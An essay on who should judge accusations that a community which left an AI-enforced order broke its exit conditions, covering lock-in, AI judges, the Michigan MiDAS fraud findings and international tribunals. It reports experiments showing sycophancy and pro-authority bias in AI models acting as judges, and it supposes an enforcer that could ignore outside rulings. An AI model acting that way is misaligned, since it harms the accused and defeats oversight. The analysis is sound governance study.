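# Who Decides Whether a Departed Group Broke Its Exit Conditions, and What May Be Done About It

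## What has to be decided when a departed group is accused of breaking its exit conditions?

Writers on the long-run future of artificial intelligence have sketched several political systems in which an AI enforces a short list of common rules and communities otherwise live as they please, some far away under their own governments. Communities that leave usually have to accept conditions. They might have to promise, for instance, never to create minds that suffer. Almost nobody has written about who should judge an accusation that such a community broke its promise, what the accuser would have to prove, or what anyone may do if the charge is upheld.

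A *departed group* is a community that has left a political system, *the order*, and now governs itself. An *exit condition* is a rule the group must still keep in return for being allowed to leave. The order's *AI enforcer* is the AI system, or set of systems, that monitors for breaches of the order's rules and can respond to them with force. *Adjudication* means deciding by a set procedure whether the group broke a condition and what follows. A *remedy* is any response to a proven or alleged violation, from an inspection to the use of force.

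The closest existing proposal is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Every spacecraft that leaves to found a colony would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman. It would stay stronger than anyone in the colony, audit how the colonists use their computers, and stop them from seizing other people's property, destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. The colonists would decide everything else. The essay acknowledges that it leaves many questions of governance open, and it describes no procedure for a colony that denies breaking these limits.

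Suppose a settlement of a million people has left the order on condition that it create no suffering minds. Some years later, the AI enforcer announces that the settlement's data centres are running such minds. The settlers answer that the programs are simulated characters used for training and entertainment, and that they feel nothing.

### Why a wrong ruling could last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They first argue that an institution could fill the gaps in a written rule by storing whole artificial minds that understand the rule and can answer questions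 about cases its drafters never imagined. The more copies the institution keeps, the less likely random damage is to corrupt most of them, and this chance falls exponentially with the number of copies. If it also spreads them widely, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

Human officials have wishes of their own, whereas an institution could test its AI systems for loyalty, reset them often and have them check one another. If something new came up, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask for its judgment. Finally, an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could carry out as much surveillance as it needed to stop anyone from overthrowing it. The paper treats the points about memory and dominance as solid but is less certain about loyalty, because it cannot rule out every way in which a learning system's values might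 drift. It also claims only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them.

William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his sketch, a dominant power gives an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, and all military and police AIs consult that same AGI "in cases of dispute or unclarity". The same system therefore acts as both judge and enforcer unless someone deliberately separates the two roles.

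Human governments often make wrong rulings, and many of these are later undone for reasons that have little to do with appeals, such as the death of the official responsible, foreign pressure or a rebellion by the injured party. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list much the same events (foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion) as the reasons why states have been unstable, and they argue that each could play a much smaller role in future. But an institution that blocks these sources of change to protect its rules also preserves its mistakes in applying them.

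The safeguards against drift would catch some of those mistakes. For high-stakes decisions, the three authors suggest running many copies of the original AI, giving each a different summary of the evidence in a different order, and letting the copies compare their conclusions. That should expose a ruling that depended on how someone presented the case. It probably wouldn't expose an error that all the copies share, such as a mistaken theory about which computations can suffer. The authors add that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep even incoherent values stable by preventing progress in philosophy, which would be needed to correct such a theory.

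Permanence is not inevitable. An institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection, and a right of appeal could be one of them. AI enforcement may also prove unreliable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States might guarantee that its AI systems will not help it trample on other states, points out that steering AI behaviour reliably is already difficult and would presumably be harder across many generations of systems. An enforcer whose behaviour drifts might eventually stop enforcing a wrong ruling, but it might also stop enforcing the right ones. If the steering does work, the exit condition could outlive its purpose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes AI-backed agreements that persist even if both parties come to regret them.

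### The decisions inside one accusation

A judge who accepts that a settlement broke its condition has answered several questions at once, and can easily get one right and another wrong.

Someone has to decide what the condition means, since its wording can determine whether an act breaks it. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* would give each person a separate world under ground rules enforced by an AI. In a debate on the forum LessWrong, one critic read these rules as forbidding the torture of any created mind and requiring every created mind to consent enthusiastically to its creation. The critic then imagined a clever AI that wants to punish a man called Steve, so it designs a variant of him who gladly consents because he believes he has a duty to exist, but who suffers horribly because of how his own mind works. This breaks neither rule, because the variant consented and nobody tortures him. The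 proposal's author replied that no neat boundary exists, and suggested requiring informed consent, backed by tests of how much of a mind's existence is miserable.

The settlement's condition bans an outcome (suffering minds), while the ELYSIUM rule bans an act (torture), so the settlement's condition would cover the unhappy copy of Steve. Taken literally, it covers far too much, since every human child suffers at some point and the settlers are presumably allowed to have children. Somebody has to decide how much suffering breaks the condition, which may be very hard. The space governance supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, says that defining torture and slavery might need serious reflection by superintelligent AI, and lists "What exactly are negatively-valenced experiences?" among the difficulties.

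**What happened?** Observers outside the settlement can learn little about what went on inside it. Forethought notes, in a passage about trade between galaxies, that computers running blissful minds probably look much the same from space as computers running copies of some particular person. An investigator would need access to the machines, to records of what ran on them and to the people who ran it. Neither silence nor a complaint from the minds themselves would settle much. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, notes that companies may train digital minds not to assert any experience, and that AI systems without consciousness may claim rights for strategic reasons.

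Reading the minds' internal states would give better evidence, if anyone could do it reliably. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* lists reliable monitoring of digital minds' welfare among the future advances that might justify lifting a preventive regime. An inspector may also have to run a program to find out whether it suffers, and if it does, the inspection causes more of the suffering that the condition forbids.

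**Who is responsible?** Suppose suffering minds ran in one data centre, on machines rented by a private firm. The settlement's government may have ordered this, tolerated it or known nothing, or an outsider may have broken in and planted the programs. International law offers a partial analogy. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) notes that a state's failure to protect civilians from killing by non-state actors may in some cases make the state responsible. By the same reasoning, the settlement could be responsible for a firm it failed to police. The analogy is weaker because the settlers may honestly have believed that the programs were tools, whereas nobody doubts that murdered civilians were people. The same paper describes telling AI persons from AI tools as the first challenge for any scheme of AI rights.

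**How serious was the breach?** If the firm ran ten thousand identical copies of one unhappy program, it may have wronged one victim or ten thousand, so estimates of the harm could differ by a factor of ten thousand even when the facts are agreed. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists parallel instances of the same program among the reasons it may be hard to say what counts as a distinct digital mind. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that many value systems would consider some outcomes involving suffering as bad as extinction or worse. That supports treating the worst cases as emergencies, but it gives much less guidance about a case confined to a single rented server room.

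**What remedy follows?** The possibilities run from an inspection to forced reabsorption, which ends the settlement's independence and returns it to the order. With digital minds, a judge could also order a pause while the case is heard, with the programs preserved, a step that has no good human equivalent. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that switching off a digital system doesn't amount to killing it, because the system already stops briefly between the ticks of its clock and this is only a longer pause. The pause would stop any suffering, and the settlers could resume the programs if there was none. The interruption would still harm the settlers, perhaps seriously if the same machines run their hospitals.

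**Who reviews the result?** Someone must be able to reopen the case when new evidence appears or the science of consciousness changes. If the body that made the ruling, or a fresh copy of it, also reviews the ruling, the review may only repeat the original reasoning.

Different bodies could make these decisions. In the settlement's case, a panel could define "suffering mind" before the settlers leave, so the accuser couldn't later stretch the definition to fit what it finds. Inspectors from both sides could establish what the data centres ran. A court could then decide who was responsible and how serious any breach was, and choose a remedy. The enforcer could carry out only that remedy, and a separate body could hear any appeal.

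Eric Neyman proposed a division along these lines for a peacekeeping AI in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). One system would decide what action to take, another would check that the action was within the night watchman's remit, and a third would act. He also suggested that a group of humans, AIs or AI-assisted humans could resolve ambiguities in the rules. Such separation doesn't happen by default. *The Enlightened Absolutists* complains that the AI company Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution that governs its Claude models, and can rewrite it whenever it likes.

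### Who pays for a mistake

A *false finding* is a ruling that a violation took place when none did. A *missed violation* is a violation that goes undetected or unproved.

A false finding does most of its harm to the million settlers, most of whom will never have been near a data centre. They may lose property, liberty or self-government over something that never happened. Other departed groups are harmed too, because they learn that keeping their conditions does not protect them from enforcement. If the programs were contented minds and the enforcer deletes them, it destroys some of the beings that the condition exists to protect.

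If a violation is missed, the minds keep suffering. They never agreed to the exit condition, and they probably can't leave. The blogger Scott Alexander faced a similar problem in his Archipelago, an imagined world of voluntary communities under a central government. A child in an abusive community may be too young to know that escape is possible. His answer, quoted by a participant in the debate on *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, was strict central laws on child-rearing and a compulsory class in which a government representative tells every child how to leave. These measures help children because a visiting official can recognise them and speak to them. But visitors may not be able to see a mind on a server, and its makers may have trained it to deny that anything is wrong.

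The two groups of victims also differ in how well they can be heard. A million settlers can protest a false finding, while the victims of a missed violation may never appear at a hearing. The enforcer will claim to speak for those missing victims. It may be sincere and correct, but an enforcer that wanted the settlement back for other reasons could make the same claim.

### Who might judge, and on what evidence

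The AI enforcer could rule on its own accusation, since it already has the surveillance data and the power to act. A neutral tribunal, with members from neither the order nor the settlement, could hear the case. Or the order and the settlement could both have seats on a joint body.

Nobody has run an order of this kind, so the evidence on how one would perform is indirect. International law has a long record of states accusing one another of breaking their obligations. Economists have modelled how punishment affects behaviour when judges make errors, and experimenters have watched people punish each other in laboratory games. Governments have automated some enforcement, researchers have tested AI systems as judges, and several groups have drafted AI treaties with provisions for inspections and disputes.

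All of this evidence comes from a world where enforcement is limited. States that accuse a neighbour usually have to worry about cost, allies and retaliation. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that inside a state, officials detect and punish only some offences because human capacity is limited, but AI agents could make possible a regime of "perfect enforcement" that finds and penalises even the most minor ones. According to the paper, such a regime would probably be a change for the worse and could obstruct legal reform.

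An enforcer may also be far stronger than everyone else put together. Forethought's nightwatchman proposal makes the enforcer this strong by design, and its authors say they would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. A settlement of a million people could not credibly threaten such a system, and might find no ally that could. It is unclear whether the enforcer would submit to anyone's ruling. One commenter on Neyman's proposal said that powerful actors have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even though they could have found people with little stake in the outcome.

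Distance could further limit the choice of judge. Forethought argues that enforcement between galaxies has to be local and preventive, because news of a violation might take millions of years to arrive. It cites an estimate that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months. A settlement within the solar system could wait for a distant tribunal to rule. An appeal from another galaxy would take at least as long to arrive as the news, so a group that left for one would have to bring a judge with it.

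## Should the AI enforcer judge its own accusations?

Letting the AI enforcer decide the settlement's case would be quick and cheap, but it would be ruling on its own accusation. This goes against the old legal maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua*, which means that nobody should be a judge in their own case.

John Locke built part of his theory of government on that maxim. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he imagines people living without a government, each entitled to punish anyone who breaks the moral law. He grants in section 13 that this would go badly, because self-love makes people favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly. In section 125, he says these people lack "a known and indifferent judge", where "indifferent" means having no stake in the dispute. Locke thought people needed a government partly to provide such a judge.

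He also applied the argument to rulers. In section 13 he argues that people are worse off under an absolute monarch, who commands a multitude and still judges his own case, than they are without a government, because then they at least don't have to submit to another person's unjust will. An AI enforcer that nobody can resist is much more like this monarch than like a quarrelling neighbour.

The comparison is weaker on motive, because Locke's reasons concern human passions and a well-built enforcer might have no vanity or wish for revenge. But the enforcer accused the settlers because it found the evidence convincing, so asking it for a verdict mostly means asking for the same opinion twice. If it is wrong about which programs can suffer, the mistake that led it to accuse the settlers will also lead it to convict them.

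In chapter 5 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that people may defend themselves against anyone who tries to punish them by an unreliable or unfair procedure, or by one whose reliability and fairness the punisher hasn't made known. He also argues that someone who punishes without taking proper care to establish guilt acts wrongly, even if the person punished turns out to be guilty.

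On this account, the settlers would have the right to reject a verdict until the enforcer had disclosed its methods to them, but they might be too weak to use that right. Nozick describes a similar imbalance in an imagined territory where people hire private protection agencies and one agency has become dominant. Everyone there has the same right to resist unreliable procedures, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to impose its own view of which procedures are unreliable.

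Nozick's test also doesn't require the judge to be a separate body. It depends on how reliable a procedure is and whether the accused can know this, so an enforcer that judged its own accusations might pass if it were accurate enough and could prove its accuracy to the settlers.

### Institutions that judge themselves

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule thinks people take the maxim that no one should judge their own case far too seriously. In "Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa" (2012), he points out that American public law often departs from it. Each house of Congress judges disputes over the election of its own members, Congress sets its own pay, and judges decide whether they are too biased to hear a case.

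Vermeule argues that many of these arrangements are sensible because outside judges have drawbacks. They usually know less about the matter. An institution loses some independence when outsiders settle its disputes, and an agency that has to hand over every case may pursue fewer of them. Sometimes everyone with authority to decide has a stake, so the case can only be decided by someone judging their own case. He treats impartiality as one good among several, and thinks designers should sometimes sacrifice it for the others.

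American courts have allowed government agencies to judge cases they investigated themselves. *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) concerned a Wisconsin medical board that had investigated a doctor and then planned to decide at a hearing whether to suspend his licence. The doctor argued that this denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, holding that combining the two roles isn't unfair in itself. Courts presume that officials are honest, and anyone who objects must show that the risk of actual bias is too high to tolerate.

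A defender of the enforcer could make all the same arguments. The enforcer would know the case better than any outsider, and it may be the only judge within reach of a group that has left for another galaxy.

In these American examples, however, outsiders can step in afterwards. Members of Congress who vote themselves a pay rise must face an election before they receive it. The Wisconsin board could suspend a licence temporarily, but it had to go to court to have one revoked, and courts could review its actions. The accused can also rebut a presumption of honesty only if there is somebody to hear the rebuttal. In an order with no outside appeal, settlers who suspected the enforcer of bias would have to take their complaint to the enforcer.

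A departed group could accept that someone must have the final word and still object to its accuser having it. Every legal system has a last judge, and allowing appeals from the enforcer to another body would only make that body the last judge. Nobody reviews the US Supreme Court's rulings on the limits of its own power, but the Court doesn't bring the prosecutions it rules on.

Vermeule's method of weighing drawbacks still seems right, and it gives different answers for different decisions. If the enforcer pauses a suspect data centre for a week on its own authority, a mistake does limited harm (assuming no hospital depends on the machines), while waiting for an outside judge might allow great harm to the minds inside. If it ends a settlement's self-government on its own authority, a mistake could last as long as the order does. Locke's worry about the monarch looks much stronger than Vermeule's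 reply in the second case.

### Speed, data and consistency

The best argument for letting the enforcer judge is that it could do things a human court could not. It could rule within minutes, which matters if the suspect programs run much faster than human brains, because they might then experience years of suffering during a one-month hearing. It could examine every record from the data centre, whereas a panel would have to rely on samples and summaries. An outside judge would also need access to the settlers' private records, so each extra judge would reduce their privacy. And a single system could interpret a condition the same way for every departed group.

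Advocates of AI in ordinary courts make a similar case. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, summarise it before attacking it: language models draw on huge amounts of text, automated processes can be objective in ways that biased humans can't, and models are cheap enough to use on a large scale. (A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system trained on text to produce text.)

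A government agency has already tried having one fast, consistent system with direct access to the records both make accusations and judge them, and the results were very bad.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraudulent benefit claims and set penalties. In many cases the system issued the finding of fraud by itself. It flagged 53,633 cases, and when the state later reviewed some of them, it found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

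The state began by reviewing more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, then turned to about 28,000 that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reviewed 14,454 of the second group and overturned 6,872 (47.5%).

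Of those 6,872 reversals, 72% came from cases where the agency wrongly assumed that a person's wages for a quarter were spread evenly over its weeks. Suppose a builder earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and honestly claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives her about $460 for every week, so she appears to have worked throughout and lied about it. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new, which suggests that a conversation before the ruling would have prevented many of the mistakes.

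The review probably cleared some people who had cheated, because the agency reversed any case that rested on averaging unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and employers often didn't. The reversal rates therefore measure findings that the agency couldn't support, a slightly larger group than findings that were false. Even with a generous allowance for this, an agency that can't support 93% of the findings it re-examines has not been judging in any useful sense.

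The people accused paid heavily. The state fund that receives fraud penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million at the time of the review. Michigan Public also reported that the legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget, and that the state had repaid $5.4 million to people wrongly found guilty. These figures don't show that anyone intended the system to produce false findings, and whether income from penalties tempts an accuser is a separate question.

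MiDAS was also much cruder than anything an order would use. It matched records, and a current AI model would probably spot the flaw in averaging if asked to look. So the 93% figure is almost no help in estimating how often an advanced enforcer would err.

The case is better evidence of how a mistake survives. The system was fast and treated everyone alike, so one false assumption condemned thousands of people before anybody stopped it. Outsiders did much of the correcting. The US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging, and Michigan congressman Sander Levin pressed the state to re-examine every case. An enforcer with a false assumption about which programs can suffer could apply it to every departed group, and the order might have no equivalent of the Department of Labor to overrule it.

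Staff involvement seems to have helped, but not nearly enough. Almost half of the findings failed on review even though an employee had taken some part in them. The two sets of cases may also have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not account for the whole drop in the failure rate from 93% to 47.5%.

### How well do AI models judge?

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal, this time with a language model as the judge. The appeal was based on a real war crimes prosecution at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The researchers varied whether the file made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling agreed with precedent (earlier decisions on the same point).

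The human judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model under test, did the reverse, as did law students who had taken part in the same experiment. The researchers tried to make the model act more like the judges by changing its instructions, but failed.

Their next study, *Silicon Formalism*, compared how GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors of fact or law. The AI models applied the rules without mistakes, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

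A judge of this kind would appeal to the settlers because it might ignore how odd or unpopular they are. But a judge that always follows the text could convict every parent in the settlement, since a ban on creating suffering minds, read literally, covers children. Posner and Saran, in a passage quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, call it a strength of human judges that they can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but grants that a loosely worded legal standard may entitle a judge to depart from the obvious reading.

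Exit conditions will probably contain plenty of loose wording, such as "reasonable precautions" against suffering. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested how models handle the word "reasonable". They asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities that the law might judge by that standard, such as how many days a government may detain an immigrant before deportation and how many weeks the police may track a suspect's car without a warrant. They asked about half of the people for a reasonable figure and the rest for an ideal one. They asked each model for a reasonable figure 20 times per question.

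The models' answers mostly stayed within the range of human answers but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour governments and corporations more than people did. The researchers call these results suggestive and ask for more systematic work. The models had almost no context and were told not to reason before answering, so they might do better with a full case file. Still, a bias towards the authorities is a particular problem in a judge deciding between an order and a small community that left it.

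An AI judge may also reward the better speaker. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in each of which at least one human judge had dissented. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges (some of them the same model with more or less time to reason) then saw the facts and one argument from each side, with the advocates assigned at random.

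Each advocate was equally likely to get either side, so if the judge ignored the advocacy, each would win about half the time. The researchers measured how far the win rates were from half. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials, the score is |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*. If one wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5.

The advocates' relative strength affected all 20 judges to some degree. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the less affected judges, with averages of about 60% to 63%.

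Some of this is healthy, since a judge should respond to a better argument. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, it won slightly more often against a copy of itself without the summary, in all eight pairings they tried. So the content of an argument had a small effect on who won.

The effect of order is harder to defend. Swapping which side came first changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, and GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had the highest on its minimal reasoning setting. A low persuadability score doesn't prove good judgment, because GPT-5 nano on that setting had also looked like one of the hardest judges to sway. It apparently couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so it often decided more or less at random.

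An enforcer with superhuman abilities would almost certainly argue better than the settlers' lawyers. If the judge is like these models, the enforcer would win some close cases on skill alone. If the enforcer is also the judge, there may be no real contest between two sides. Suttle and Lillis also tested one-sided hearings, in which each model decided a case from the bare facts and then saw an argument for the opposite result. The large models from the three American companies changed their answer in 7% to 19% of cases. Every other model except Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in at least 70% of cases.

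Better instructions may not remove these faults. Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim (abstract in Roth, 2026, in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*) gave models moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem, where saving several people means sacrificing one. GPT-4 chose to save the most people and essentially ignored an instruction to decide by moral duties instead. A later OpenAI model, o3-mini, followed that instruction but didn't balance duties against consequences when told to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human answers. An order's founders might write careful guidance for their AI judge, only for it to follow just the parts that fit how it already tends to decide.

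Grimmelman and colleagues conclude that language models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Small changes to a model, its settings or its instructions can alter its answer, sometimes enough to change who wins. They add that even a stable answer might measure the wrong thing, and that a persuasive opinion is no evidence that sound legal reasoning produced it. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models' readings of legal text were unstable and poorly matched human judgments.

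These verdicts may soon be out of date. Stronger models have already replaced most of those in the experiments, and among the models that Suttle and Lillis tested, the large ones held up much better than the small ones against a one-sided argument. By the time anybody founds an order, AI judges may well be more consistent and better informed than any human court. A bigger problem with this evidence is that almost all of it concerns law. The experimenters supplied the facts, and the models decided what followed from them. The settlement's case depends on whether certain programs feel anything, and a perfect score on the law of car accidents is very little evidence that a model can judge that.

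### A human signature

One popular safeguard is to let an AI do the work and have a human approve the result. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that resolves disputes outside the courts, already does this. Its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a system for two-party construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The AAA trained the system on its past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

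*AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes a process in which one party files a claim and the other responds. The AI identifies the claims, organises the evidence, and writes a summary and a draft of the award (the arbitrator's decision). A human arbitrator can revise or reject the draft and must sign the final version. The parties check whether the AI has understood their submissions before the case goes further. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) estimates that this process is 20% to 25% faster and 35% to 45% cheaper than ordinary arbitration on documents alone.

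The AAA's design is sensible for its purpose. Both parties have to agree to use the AI arbitrator, and if either refuses, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator. The AAA also isn't a party to the dispute and has no claim against the builder. Settlers judged by their own accuser would have neither protection. They might have accepted the enforcer's jurisdiction when they left, but perhaps only because the order would not have let them go otherwise.

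A human signature may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Gorer warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong, and fears that arbitrators could end up reviewing AI output instead of judging for themselves. The AAA cases at least involve contracts and invoices that a human can read. A person who signs off the enforcer's ruling on a data centre may be unable to follow the analysis of a single program, let alone thousands, in which case the signature would mainly give others someone to blame.

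A person who can inspect the evidence independently and loses nothing by refusing to sign would be a much better check. The step where the parties correct the AI's summary would be too. If the enforcer had described the suspect programs as "captive minds", the settlers could object before that description shaped the rest of the case.

### Whose AI is judging?

Evidence that an AI can judge well doesn't settle whether the accuser's own AI should judge. If tests showed that a certain model decides cases better than any human court, that would be a strong reason to let the model hear the settlement's case, but not to let the enforcer choose the model, write the case file and rule on it.

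The choice of model alone can decide a case. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five leading AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable deal appears and they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. The models were giving business advice, not acting as judges. But if they differ as much about what an exit condition requires, whoever picks the judge can pick the outcome without tampering with anything. An enforcer could do this in good faith, since it would naturally regard the model that shares its reading as the competent one.

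Using several models helps less than one might hope. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three recent models and a group of human annotators graded pieces of legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another far more than the humans did. Yet even the model closest to the human ranking, GPT-5.5, had a correlation with it of only 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models were grading reasoning, a more forgiving task than deciding cases, and the humans' own disagreement limits how closely anything could match them. Still, the models came from three companies and shared a pattern that the humans didn't, and copies of a single enforcer would presumably share even more.

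The study also found essentially no relationship between the quality of a model's reasoning and whether its prediction matched the court's decision. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner raised a related problem in his lecture, that the reasons a model gives may not be what drove its decision. The settlers could read a long and careful ruling from the enforcer and still not know whether it had already decided the case when it made the accusation.

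An enforcer might offer to hear an appeal against its own ruling. Suttle and Lillis provide some evidence of how that could go. They repeated their one-sided test, this time showing the model its earlier decision. GPT-5.1, on its medium reasoning setting, changed its answer in 17% of cases when it saw only the facts and the opposing argument, but in 11% when it also saw its earlier decision. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, the rate rose from 11% to 55%. The researchers connect this jump with sycophancy, the habit of giving in to whoever is asking. Neither result is what an appellant needs, since GPT-5.1 slightly favored its earlier answer and Claude often abandoned its own for reasons that may have had nothing to do with the merits.

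The enforcer can still have a role in the case. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) describes a proposal by Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath to go through the steps of a court's work and find those a model could perform well without offending due process. The same approach suits the order. The enforcer is well placed to raise an alarm, preserve the records and impose a short pause that the settlers can challenge, but it is badly placed to decide whether its alarm was justified, and even worse placed to make a permanent ruling on that basis.

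If no other judge is within reach, the order could still limit the damage. Before the settlers leave, it could agree with them on a judging model that the enforcer doesn't control. The settlers could have an AI advocate as capable as the enforcer's. The judge could hear every case twice, with the order of the arguments reversed, and treat a changed verdict as a sign that the charge hasn't been proved. These steps would address some of the faults the experiments found, but would do little about a false belief that the enforcer, the judge and the advocate all share. They would also work only if the enforcer accepted a ruling it had the power to ignore.

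## Would a neutral tribunal do better?

The settlers would probably feel safer before judges who had no part in the accusation. Nobody can guarantee a fair-minded judge, but the founders of a court can decide who appoints the judges, who pays them, whether they can investigate for themselves, and whether both sides accept the court's authority before a dispute arises.

Choosing impartial judges is difficult even when many states share the choice. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has 15 judges, whom the General Assembly and the Security Council elect for nine-year terms. No state picks the panel for its own case, though a state without a judge of its nationality on the bench can add one. *Why States Create International Tribunals* (Helfer and Slaughter, 2005) mentions evidence that the Court's judges still favour the countries that appointed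 them and countries similar to their own in wealth and political system. These biases may partly cancel out on a large bench, but only if its judges come from different kinds of countries.

Pay matters because whoever controls a court's budget and staff can put pressure on judges whose rulings they dislike. For a court inside the order, the budget would include computing power and perhaps physical protection. An AI judge running on the enforcer's machines would depend on the enforcer for its existence, which would give the enforcer much more power over it than control of a salary would.

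An old border dispute shows why a court also needs investigators. The United States and Mexico had agreed that their border would follow the Rio Grande if the river drifted gradually, but not if it suddenly jumped to a new channel. After a flood in 1864 the river was in a different place, and nobody had good records of where it had been just before. Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, use the case to explain that each government can find experts who favour its claim and withhold land records that don't, while a tribunal with the right powers can hire its own scientists and demand records from both. In the settlement's case, the enforcer holds the surveillance data and the settlers hold the machines, so either could mislead a court that read only what the parties sent it.

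A party that expects to lose has good reason to stay away from court, so both parties have to accept the court's jurisdiction in advance. States are wary of doing this. When Helfer and Slaughter wrote, only 64 of the UN's 191 members had accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, many of them with exceptions. The order and the settlers could sign such an agreement at the moment of departure, before either knows which cases it is likely to lose. But the settlers have the least bargaining power then, because they still need permission to go.

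### Do states obey independent judges?

Posner and Yoo argue that independence makes international courts less effective. They call a tribunal dependent when the disputing states choose its members for that one dispute, and independent when its judges already hold fixed terms and can hear a case that one side would rather avoid.

Their reasoning starts from the absence of a world police force. States often keep a treaty because each fears what the other will do if it cheats. When they disagree about what the treaty means or what happened, a tribunal can give them a neutral answer. The loser will accept it if obeying is less harmful to its interests than giving up the future benefits of adjudication. This works only while both states prefer the rulings to a breakdown. An arbitrator who hopes for more work has a reason to issue such rulings. A judge with a guaranteed term can instead follow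 moral ideals or the interests of outsiders, and the losing state may then ignore the ruling.

To test this, Posner and Yoo score tribunals from 0 to 5 for independence and compare how often states obey them. One-off arbitration scores 0. A historical survey of 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989 gives the outcome for 220, and the losing state complied in 206 of those (94%). Counting every case without a recorded outcome as noncompliance lowers the rate to 44%. The ICJ scores 4 in cases under its general jurisdiction, and states fully complied with 40% of those judgments. It scores 2 in cases brought by special agreement or under a particular treaty, where full compliance was 72%.

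The European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights fit the theory poorly, since both score 4 on the independence scale and have compliance rates of about 80%. Posner and Yoo set them aside because, they argue, Europe is a political community with shared institutions, so its courts work more like national ones. Helfer and Slaughter find this unpersuasive. They also list 15 international courts that the study left out, all independent by its own scale, and cite a count in which over 80% of all international cases up to 2002 came in the final 13 years of that period. It would be odd for states to keep creating and using independent courts that didn't serve their interests.

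That count probably reflects mostly Europe, since Posner and Yoo find about 12,800 cases at the European Court of Justice alone. Governments also choose where to send each dispute, so a good court that attracts hard cases can have the same compliance rate as a bad court that attracts easy ones. Posner and Yoo admit this and make the weaker claim that there is no evidence that independent tribunals are more effective. The figures support that claim, but not much more.

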